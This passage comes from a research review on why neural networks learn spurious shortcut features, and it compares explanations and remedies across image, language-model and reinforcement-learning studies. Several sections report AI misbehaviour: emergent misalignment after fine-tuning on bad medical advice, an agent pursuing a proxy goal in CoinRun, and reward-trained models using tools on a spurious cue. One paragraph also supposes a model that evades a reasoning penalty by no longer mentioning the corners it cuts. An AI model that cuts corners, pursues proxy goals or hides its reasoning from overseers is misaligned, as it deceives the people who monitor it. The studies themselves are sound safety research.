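Researchers have tried two ways around this limit. In one, Chiang and colleagues used searches without gradients that improve a solution step by step, for instance by changing one weight at a time. The slides for *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) show such runs with ten classes and up to 1,000 examples. Accuracy was similar to SGD's, but Chiang and colleagues point out that these runs do not directly support the volume explanation. The path a step-by-step search takes may also favour easy features.

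Mingard and colleagues (2021) estimated how likely random networks are to compute a given function, and concluded that SGD behaves much like a random draw from the networks that fit the data. Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this estimate requires infinitely wide networks.

Random guessing works when it starts from the weights of a large pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of language models, kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by vote. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training, although some of the gain came from better-formatted answers. Random changes were more likely to help larger models.

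The search started from weights produced by ordinary pretraining, so this result does not show what random search would find from scratch. It does suggest a way to compare random search with gradient descent when fine-tuning a large model on data where two features compete. Gan and Isola measured how well the models did on tasks such as mathematics and coding, but did not measure which features the models used.

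### Where blind search provably fails

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler problem that allows an exact comparison of the two methods. The model has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. The rows of the true table are combinations of a few patterns, but many other tables give the same sums. The model represents the table as a product of matrices, much like the multilayer linear networks.

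Blind search provably gets worse as the matrices become wider, until it does no better than a random weight setting chosen without looking at the data. When the matrices are very wide, the entries of the final table behave like independent random numbers, so matching the measured sums gives no information about the unmeasured ones. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small starting weights finds the simple table. In this case, the solution is simple because of the path gradient descent takes, since most weight settings that fit the data do not produce a simple table.

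Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks whose layers have a product of fixed overall size, blind search improves with more layers until it reconstructs the table perfectly. The experiments on images do not show this pattern.

| Study | Effect of width on blind search | Effect of depth on blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, LeNet | Better at matched loss | Not the focus of the comparison |
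| Peleg and Hein, three image networks | Little change | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues, products of matrices | Worse | Better |

Researchers disagree about the effect of width in LeNet because they matched the losses differently. When Peleg and Hein rescaled the outputs by how sharply they respond to the input, instead of by the size of the weights, accuracy at a matched loss fell as width increased. The theorem about width applies only to units for which negating the input negates the output, such as linear units, so it excludes ReLU. It is also compatible with Madhow and Wang's theorem, whose error bound grows in proportion to width. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe recent experiments on the question as seemingly contradictory.

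### Flat regions and discarded information

A solution is flat if its weights can change in many directions without raising the loss much. Flatness and volume are closely related, because a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2ᴺ times the volume, which is about 10³⁰ times for 100 weights.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* gives a reason why a simple rule might be flat. If a network has 100 weights and each of four training pictures fixes one combination of them, at least 96 directions leave the training outputs unchanged. Suppose an early layer reduces the gull and the mallard to the same signal, "water", and the woodpecker and the wren to "land". All later layers then respond identically to the two pictures in each pair. If the earlier weights add no separate constraints, the four pictures fix only two combinations, which leaves 98 free directions.

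The number of combinations that the data fix is one form of effective dimension. With squared loss, the region within a small tolerance ε of zero loss has a width of about √ε in each fixed direction. If c directions are fixed, its volume is proportional to

ε^(c/2).

Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.0001 this gives a volume of 10⁻⁸ for four fixed directions and 10⁻⁴ for two, so the rule that discards more information occupies about 10,000 times as much volume. The local learning coefficient, which the researchers measured in the experiment on algebraic groups, generalizes this exponent to regions with more complicated shapes.

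The background rule and the shape rule both discard information, but the background rule may do so earlier. An early layer can average a picture's colours, while to recognise a shape the network must keep details until it can combine them. That could make the background rule flatter, but the evidence for the general idea is mixed. In tests on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the number of free directions poorly predicted which solution training would find. In further tests, larger networks were less likely to end at a solution with extra free directions, perhaps because they had many more ordinary solutions.

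Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the region around each trained network by moving away from it in 500 random directions and recording how far they could go before the training loss passed a threshold. A network trained on all 60,000 digit images also fits any 1% of them, and it recognises new digits much better than a network trained only on that 1%. Yet with the loss measured on the 1% alone, the network trained on all the images occupied a much smaller region. A solution can therefore sit in a large, flat region because there are too few data to rule it out.

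More training data shrank almost all the regions, but those of the poorer solutions shrank faster. Minority examples might similarly shrink the background rule's region until it is smaller than the shape rule's, which would parallel the description-length account of why networks change features. But Fan and colleagues did not test competing features. In two of their tasks, including modular arithmetic, training also found solutions whose regions were smaller than those of solutions found with larger datasets. They suggest that many small regions together could still have the largest total volume.

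These measurements are rough because they follow only straight lines and the longest line dominates the estimate. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant can also change how flat a ReLU network appears without changing its function.

### The order of learning and the frequency of patterns

Outside the study of shortcuts, the best evidence for the path explanation is that networks learn different kinds of pattern in a consistent order. They tend to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts, a tendency called spectral bias. Frequency here means how quickly the label changes as the input changes, not how fine the details in a picture are. Parity is an extreme case of high frequency because flipping any one of the relevant bits changes the answer.

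Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, review a second ordering of what networks learn, based on the statistics of the data. Networks first learn how the class averages differ, then how pairs of input values vary together, then more complicated relationships. Similarly, early in training, language models' predictions reflect how common each token is, then which pairs of tokens occur together, then which triples. Neither ordering follows simply from the other, because the first describes the learned function and the second describes the data.

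Biderman and colleagues suggest that both may have the same cause. Networks may favour the patterns that occur most often in the training data, and in natural data these may happen to be simple. Tachet des Combes, Lim and their colleagues have proved that networks learn frequent features sooner, which gives this explanation some support.

Even artificial data do not fully separate a feature's frequency from its complexity. The three-slab feature splits the positive examples into two groups, and XOR splits the whole dataset into four. A complex feature often has to be learned from smaller groups of examples, even if the feature as a whole is present in every example.

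Frequency cannot explain everything, though. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, matching colours and shapes were equally common, yet decoders recovered colour better than shape even from untrained networks, which pattern frequency in the training data could not have affected.

### What changes under each explanation

The explanations make different predictions about what happens if the training data stay the same and something else changes.

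| Change | Path explanation | Volume explanation | Frequency explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The preferred feature can change | Little effect if training can reach most solutions | Little effect |
| Activation function | Changes if learning speeds change | Changes if the common functions change | Little effect |
| Optimiser | The preferred feature can change | Little effect | Little effect |

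Some tests of the starting weights favour the path explanation. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, varying the scale of these weights changed SGD's result by more than 12 percentage points but had no effect on blind search. Starting from pretrained weights also made Lim and colleagues' network rely less on colour and more on the animal. However, the architecture can outweigh the starting point. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, training did not end at a complex solution.

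In the coloured-digit experiment, changing the activation function changed which feature the networks used, even though the data stayed the same. Frequency alone can't explain this, but the result is consistent with both of the other explanations.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that networks trained with many different optimisers all generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests that much of the benefit does not depend on the training method. But optimisers that all tend to find good solutions can still favour different features. In *The Rich and the Simple* and *To Use or not to Use Muon*, for example, switching from gradient descent to Adam or Muon changed what networks learned from the same data. The volume of solutions alone would not predict these differences, because changing the optimiser does not change the set of solutions.

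These results suggest that the architecture makes some functions much easier to find, and that the training method can still change which of them is found. However, the comparisons with blind search measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not reliance on a spurious feature. A direct test would give both methods the same small training set, in which the spurious and intended features fit the labels equally well, and compare how often each method settles on each feature. The volume explanation predicts that gradient descent would settle on each feature about as often as blind search does. If a guess fits 16 labels once in 65,536 draws, collecting 2,000 fitting networks by blind search would take about 130 million draws.

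## Evidence from language models and trained agents

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights and had to build both features during training. A pretrained language model already represents many features, so fine-tuning may only need to connect one of them to the label. How easily the model learns to use a feature therefore depends on its pretraining as well as on the feature's form. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT and showed that such models can still end up with different rules, but they did not measure how easy each rule was to learn.

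### Two text features that always coincide

A 2026 experiment compared 37 two-valued features of short passages, such as whether a passage was in Spanish or English, was code or prose, or made accurate or false claims. The researchers trained classifiers on passages in which two features always coincided, for example Spanish code and English prose, so either feature alone was enough to predict the label. They then tested the classifiers on the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code. A fine-tuned language model sorted these passages by language.

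Both classes covered the same topics, and the researchers matched the lengths of the test passages but not the training passages. They trained two kinds of classifier on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For the first, they fine-tuned all the model's weights to output "X" or "Y" after a passage. For the second, called a probe, they left the model unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to its activations, averaged over the passage. They tested 663 pairs of features and, for each pair, trained on both ways of matching the two features' values.

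To measure which feature a classifier followed, they averaged its log-odds in the two conflicting combinations. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers, so a value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength S, chosen so that

preference for A over B ≈ S_A − S_B.

Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. The stronger feature won in 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

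Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn almost any other feature that accompanied the lies in its training data. The ranking was similar in four other models with up to 32 billion weights. Rank correlations with the original ranking were at least 0.98 for probes and between 0.82 and 0.92 for fine-tuning.

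### Do the model's activations predict the winner?

The researchers calculated the strengths from the training results, so the strengths alone cannot explain why a model settles on one feature over another. But they also measured how far each feature shifted the model's average activations before fine-tuning.

For probes, a short calculation shows why this shift should matter. Suppose that feature A adds a vector a or −a to the activations, and feature B adds b or −b. The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −a − b, and a simple linear classifier measures activations along the direction a + b. For a passage in which A is positive and B is negative, this gives

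(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe therefore follows the feature with the longer vector. If the vectors are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 1, the result is 8, compared with 10 for a training passage. The one-layer linear model gave the same ratio, 0.8, for feature scales of 3 and 1. The measured probe strengths fitted the pattern well, even for a random string of characters inserted into the text.

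Fine-tuning followed the activations less closely. The rank correlation between strength and activation shift was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the shift over the passage, and 0.85 when they measured it at the last token before the answer. This is fairly good evidence that ease, measured beforehand, predicts which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The evidence is correlational, but the researchers also intensified some losing features, for instance by making every sentence of a passage a lie. This reversed 58% of the closest fine-tuning contests and left the clear ones unchanged.

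### Where a single strength per feature fails

Some results depended on how the researchers paired the features. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. A fixed strength for each feature cannot explain both results. Such reversals were rare, and almost all occurred with fine-tuning. This agrees with the calculation for probes, in which reversing the pairing replaces b with −b and leaves |a|² − |b|² unchanged.

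When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave the same answer to almost every passage. Repeating the training sometimes changed which feature the model learned. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models towards it but had little effect on probes, so the wording of a task can also help determine which of two similarly strong features a model learns.

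The researchers also added examples that contradicted the stronger feature. The number of these examples mattered more than their share of the data, roughly as the description-length account predicts, because each exception lengthens the description needed to keep the easier rule. In another test, they added all the passages with one missing combination of features, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifiers then handled the fourth combination correctly in 69% of pairs, but the method failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

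AI tools did much of this work. The main researcher thinks the overall account has about an 80% chance of being correct, and that at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong.

### Narrow and general bad advice

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers in one field often makes it behave badly in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model can fit a training set of bad medical advice equally well by giving bad advice only about medicine or by behaving badly in general. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

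Mixing in good advice from other fields did not teach the model the narrow rule. The model still became misaligned in general when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with less bad advice it learned neither rule well. The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

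They then compared the two solutions in three ways, using three types of small trainable addition to an otherwise unchanged model.

- **Loss and size.** They scaled each addition up and down and recorded the training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, and it usually did so with smaller weights.
- **Noise.** When they added random noise to the weights, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
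- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, it returned to the general solution.

The narrow model has a higher training loss than the general model, so the two trained solutions do not fit the data equally well. The two rules would tie if a model could follow each one perfectly, because every training question is medical. But the narrow model also has to recognise medical questions, and Soligo, Turner and colleagues have suggested, without testing it, that rare failures to do so could explain its higher loss. Suppose the general model gives each harmful token a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Suppose the narrow model gives a probability of 0.6 on 95% of the examples, but mistakes the rest for non-medical questions and gives 0.001. Its average loss is 0.83, even though it does better on almost every example. However, language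 models usually recognise medical questions easily, so such failures may be too rare to matter.

Both solutions were trained on the same data, but the narrow one was trained with an extra penalty, which may have caused part of its higher loss. The experiment measured ease only after training, through the size and stability of the finished solutions. It did not show why pretraining makes general misbehaviour so easy to produce.

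### Preferences that go with length

Developers also fine-tune language models on comparisons in which a person marks the better of two answers. Some train a reward model on the comparisons and use its scores to train the language model. Others train the language model directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In either case, people may mark the longer answer as better more often, even if they care only about quality.

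*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Its margin on a comparison is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. While the margins are small, minimising the logistic loss amounts to bringing every margin as close as possible to the same target.

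An invented example shows how a model can learn to favor longer answers. Suppose the preferred answer is always better, by 1 point in half of the comparisons and by 3 points in the other half. It is also the longer answer nine times out of ten, whatever the difference in quality. Quality alone ranks every pair correctly, but its margins are three times as large in some pairs as in others. The length difference is the same in most comparisons, so adding it makes the margins more even. With a target margin of 1 and a length difference of +1 or −1, the best-fitting weights are 0.30 for quality and 0.33 for length. The model then slightly prefers a longer answer that is 1 point worse.

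More comparisons from the same source would not change these weights. Moya and colleagues prove that a spurious feature generally receives some weight if it differs on average between preferred and rejected answers, or if its differences correlate with differences in quality. The two effects can cancel. In the example, length would get no weight if the preferred answer were always better by the same amount, or if the labels depended only on quality and were random in exactly the way the logistic loss assumes.

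Quality alone would rank every training pair correctly, but the solution with the lowest loss uses length, so the solutions are not tied. This makes the case closer to the structural failure that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The proof does not depend on how easy the features are to compute, because the model receives both directly. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models favoured lists even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. A difference in averages cannot explain this either, but a correlation between lists and other features could.

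The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers and picks the "winner" at random. (These ties are between answers, not between solutions with the same loss.) If the model's margin on such a pair is M, the average loss is

½ log(1 + e^(−M)) + ½ log(1 + e^M),

which is lowest when M is zero. The answers have the same quality, so training can reduce M only by reducing the weight on other features in which they differ. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a pair has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally.

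The researchers tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, by having it choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. In training, features such as street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The table shows the model's accuracy when the test data kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

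| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between the last two rows. The experiment controlled how strongly the features correlated with value but did not measure how easily the model could use each one.

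### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. Two policies, or rules for choosing actions, earn the same reward if they take the same actions in every training situation, even if they respond to different features. Similarly, two models trained on labelled examples can have the same loss while relying on different features.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed an agent relying on a spurious feature in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

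An agent that ignores the coin can still hit it by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

The part of the agent that chose actions learned to move right, while the critic, the part that estimated future reward, learned to predict high reward near the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest there whether or not a coin was present. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials.

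The experiment controlled the position of the coin but did not measure how easy each goal was to learn. Langosco and colleagues write that moving right appears to be easier to learn, but they infer this from the outcome. They suggest that agents may prefer such substitute goals because these goals involve simpler features or provide more frequent feedback.

### When a few levels break the tie

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was also enough, and that the agent then found them anywhere.

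Such a small share of exceptions may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can still be nearly optimal if the levels that expose it are rare. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and 2% of levels separate the two goals, a policy that is perfect on the other levels averages at most 0.02 below the best possible reward. A training method that stops within that margin could return that policy. The theorem shows that this can happen, but it doesn't predict which policy training will find. In CoinRun, the agents did respond to the 2%.

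In another task from Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The number of exceptions needed to change an agent's goal therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Colour and shape in mazes

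Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found problems with the explanation that colour is easier to learn than shape. The images the agent received were so small that the line was invisible about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. As in their test with red and green lines, the result depended partly on which colour channel, red or green, an agent used to find yellow.

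Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. It was the only object in the maze, so its colour and shape identified it equally well. When each agent then had to choose between pairs of other objects, shape usually mattered more than colour. Of the 108 agents they analysed first, 96 had a second stage of training with its own target object.

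Their model of the results gives each feature a value and a learning rate. Training on an object raises the values of its features, in proportion to their learning rates, until the values add up to a target. If two features start at zero and have learning rates of 9 and 1, they end up with 90% and 10% of the total, as in the one-layer linear model.

The model also describes what happens when the target object changes. Suppose the learning rates are equal and the target total is 1. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If training then switches to black crosses, "cross" already supplies half of the total, so it rises only to 0.75 and "black" reaches 0.25. "Red" stays at 0.5, so the agent still values it more than "black". Brown and Young observed the same kinds of effect in their agents. Old goals persisted, and a familiar feature held back the learning of a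 new one, much as in gradient starvation.

They estimated the learning rates from the agents' choices rather than measuring beforehand how easy each feature was to learn. However, rates estimated from agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two stages, which is a stronger test than fitting the same data. Each agent was trained with only one random seed, and a version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well.

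### Language models that learn from rewards

Many language models now learn from rewards for correct final answers. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such training favours a shortcut if the shortcut predicts the reward so well that proper reasoning adds nothing. They define how easy a feature is to learn by the number of examples needed, but they assume, without measuring, that shortcuts need fewer.

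*Spurious Tool Use* tests a similar idea with a 7-billion-parameter language model that could search the web or run code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for code. In one version, every factual question and no mathematics problem began with a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer. After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems that had the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would hardly have revealed that the tag affected tool use.

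Tags that suggested programming had little effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems instead. The model had made little progress on those problems, so it may not have learned a reliable behavior for the tags to trigger. The researchers therefore moved the tags to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer. Searches on mathematics problems then rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. The web tag was just as reliable a cue as the programming tags but had a much larger effect, presumably because pretraining had linked its meaning to searching.

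The researchers chose the tags' meanings before training, so they did not infer this form of ease from the outcome. But they did not measure how strongly the model associated each tag with a tool, and they trained only one model per condition.

A penalty, like a reward, can fail to distinguish between different solutions. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cutting corners on a task. The model could avoid the penalty by cutting fewer corners or by no longer mentioning them. The penalty alone would not favour either response, so the outcome could depend on which one the model learns more easily.

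## Interventions that test the explanation

Besides tie training, researchers have tried remedies that each target one suspected cause of shortcut learning. Each remedy also tests whether its suspected cause matters, because removing a real cause should change which feature a network uses. However, a remedy can work for a different reason than its inventors expected.

### Limiting the margin

If gradient starvation, the loss of gradient from examples with large margins, holds back the core feature, keeping the margins small should help the feature develop. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues test this with spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the network's output f to the logistic loss:

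log(1 + e^(−M)) + (λ/2)f².

M is again the margin, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6. If the background alone gave the gull on the ocean a margin of 5, the penalty would push it down. For the mallard in the forest, whose margin would be −5, the penalty would strengthen the push towards the correct answer from 0.99 to 1.49.

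One experiment used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training set and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test set. Standard training reached a test accuracy of 23.7%, and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalty did not stop the network from learning colour. On test pictures that showed only the colour, the network trained with the penalty did as badly as the standard one, at 9.4%. But it was less confident in those answers, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

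This experiment is not a clean test of starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. That makes reliance on colour a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. Spectral decoupling reduced this reliance, but training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. The researchers also used the test data to choose the settings.

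On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used a penalty that pulled the outputs towards a nonzero target, with a separate target and strength for each of the two hair colour classes. Accuracy on blond men, the rarest combination of hair colour and gender, rose from 40.4% to 83.2%. However, these four settings could also have corrected for the rarity of blond hair.

### Making the margins equal

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, by Puli, Zhang and colleagues, gives a different reason why the same penalty works. In their linear task, one input always equalled the label. A spurious input, ten times as large, matched the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 inputs were random noise. A linear model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the spurious input matched the label in only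 10% of examples. The model had used the spurious input to classify the training examples where it matched the label, and had used the noise to memorise the rest.

Again let C and S be what the core and spurious features contribute to the margin on majority examples. Ignoring noise, the margin is C + S on those examples and C − S on minority examples, so the margins are equal only if S is zero. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer inputs than training examples uses only the core feature if its margins on all the training examples are equal. The standard loss does not favour equal margins, because it approaches zero as long as every margin keeps growing.

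They therefore tested four losses that rise again once the margin passes a certain point, an approach they call margin control. One is spectral decoupling. Another penalises log(1 + f²), which grows more slowly than f². A third follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin u and then rises, so that margins of u + 1 and u − 1 give the same loss. The fourth multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

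The table shows accuracy on the worst combination of label and spurious feature, with the range across the four losses. The CivilComments task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic group. "Groups known" means the researchers could use the spurious feature's value in the validation data, which are separate examples used to choose settings.

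| Dataset | Standard, groups known | Margin control, groups known | Standard, groups unknown | Margin control, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

All four losses beat standard training on every dataset, but each figure is an average of only two runs. Changing the learning rate and weight decay alone shifted the result of standard training on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these settings limit the margins too. In their best standard run, majority and minority examples had similar losses, which is consistent with this suggestion but doesn't prove it.

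They also show that their linear task violates an assumption in the theory behind spectral decoupling, yet the penalty still works on it. Its success is therefore weak evidence for gradient starvation in particular.

A penalty on the margin is the same for two rules with the same outputs, so neither account implies that limiting the margin can break an exact tie between them. In the one-layer model with scales of 3 and 1, any loss that depends only on the margin changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. If they start at zero, the spurious share stays at 90%.

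### Shortcuts that survive margin control

If the pull towards large margins were the only cause, a strong enough penalty should remove the bias. Lim and colleagues prove that in linear networks it need not. As λ grows, the relative weights on different features approach those that squared loss would give. A strong penalty keeps the outputs small, and for small outputs the logistic loss is close to log 2 − yf/2. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

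(λ/2)(f − y/(2λ))²,

plus a constant. This is a squared loss with the label scaled down to 1/(2λ), which makes all the weights smaller but leaves the decision boundary where it was. In the earlier example of two clusters with 95% and 5% of the data, the large cluster's direction would still have about ten times the weight of the small one's.

This result is consistent with the proof about equal margins because the two datasets differ. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core input has exactly the same size in every example, so a linear model can give all of them the same margin. In Lim and colleagues' data, examples vary within each cluster and no linear model can make the margins exactly equal, so minimizing squared loss trades errors on rare examples against errors on common ones.

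Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, using the standard loss, squared loss and spectral decoupling separately. Test accuracy was about 82% with each. A two-layer network trained on coloured digits, with m = 0.05, reached about 92% under all three losses, compared with more than 98% when the digits had no added colour. Limiting the margin therefore left much of the bias in place. But Lim and colleagues used a single penalty strength, 0.1, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned theirs and set it separately for each class. The theorem is stronger evidence than these experiments that margins are not the only cause, although it covers only linear networks and clustered data.

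### Finding minority examples from early mistakes

If a network learns the spurious feature first, most minority examples should be among its early mistakes. *Just Train Twice* uses those mistakes to choose which examples to emphasise:

1. Train a network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect all the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set in which those examples appear many times and all others appear once.
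4. Train a second network on the new set.

On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst combination from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 47.2% to 81.1%.

The first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%) in Waterbirds. These pictures made up 19% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. The method worked best when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs. With too little training, its mistakes are less informative, and with too much, it memorises the exceptions and makes few mistakes.

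The spurious feature caused only some of the mistakes. The reported rates imply that the first network misclassified about 257 pictures, slightly more than half of which were waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of waterbirds in the training data. When they removed these pictures from the list of mistakes, accuracy on the worst combination fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from correcting the imbalance between the two kinds of bird.

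Replacing each misclassified picture with a random one from the same combination of bird and background lowered the result only to 86%. The method seems to work by changing how much weight each combination receives, and which pictures it uses from each combination seems to matter little.

The method needs no background labels for the training pictures, but it still depends on having them for some validation pictures. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy, accuracy on the worst combination was only 62.5%. A validation set of 119 pictures with background labels was enough to raise it to 86.9%.

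### When a network learns both features together

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when a network does not learn the spurious feature clearly before the core one. In their parity task, the network learned the simple spurious parity well before the core one, and its early mistakes identified the minority examples. In their staircase task, where the two learning phases overlapped, the early mistakes included some majority examples and missed some minority ones, so they did not reliably separate the two groups.

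The Jaccard score is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. On the staircase task, the score between the predicted and true minority examples never reached 0.5, and repeating the predicted examples did not improve accuracy on the worst combination. The same failure occurred with joined pictures in which the spurious half was harder to learn than usual.

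The score alone would be weak evidence of failure, because the method worked in the original Waterbirds experiment even though the mistakes there score only about 0.3 by the same calculation. That score is low because the mistakes include so many waterbirds on water. The lack of improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence. It shows that the method depends on a gap in learning time, as its rationale implies, and that standard benchmarks may make it look more general than it is because their spurious features are so easy to learn.

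### Refitting only the last layer

A network may learn the core feature but give it too little weight in the final answer. If so, changing only the last layer's weights should be enough to recover the core feature, because that layer usually computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network on the usual unbalanced data, then kept the earlier layers fixed and replaced the last layer with one fitted to a small set with equal numbers of each combination of label and spurious feature.

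On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The fixed layers must therefore have contained enough information about the birds to allow the improvement on the worst combination.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues varied the minority share and tested the networks, without refitting them, on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. For ordinary pictures, the table shows accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. For grey backgrounds, it shows accuracy on the worse of the two kinds of bird.

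| Minority share m in training | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 0 | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even after training on images in which bird and background always matched, the networks could recognise birds once the misleading background was removed. However, they started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they may already have had features for recognising birds before training on Waterbirds. The experiment shows that the bird features survived training on the shortcut, but not that this training produced them.

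Qiu and colleagues' simpler networks, which have separate spurious and core units, provide a possible explanation for why refitting works. Refitting the last layer greatly reduced the weight on the spurious units relative to the core units. This change is expected when majority and minority examples are balanced (m = 0.5), because the loss is then lowest when the spurious feature contributes nothing.

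Refitting on the unbalanced training data also improved robustness when combined with a strong penalty on the last layer's weights. Balanced data may therefore account for only part of the benefit.

### When there is no core feature to recover

A new last layer can only recombine what the earlier layers compute. If those layers respond in the same way to a gull and a woodpecker on the same background, no final weights can separate the two birds. Refitting the last layer should therefore fail when an easy feature has kept the network from learning the core feature.

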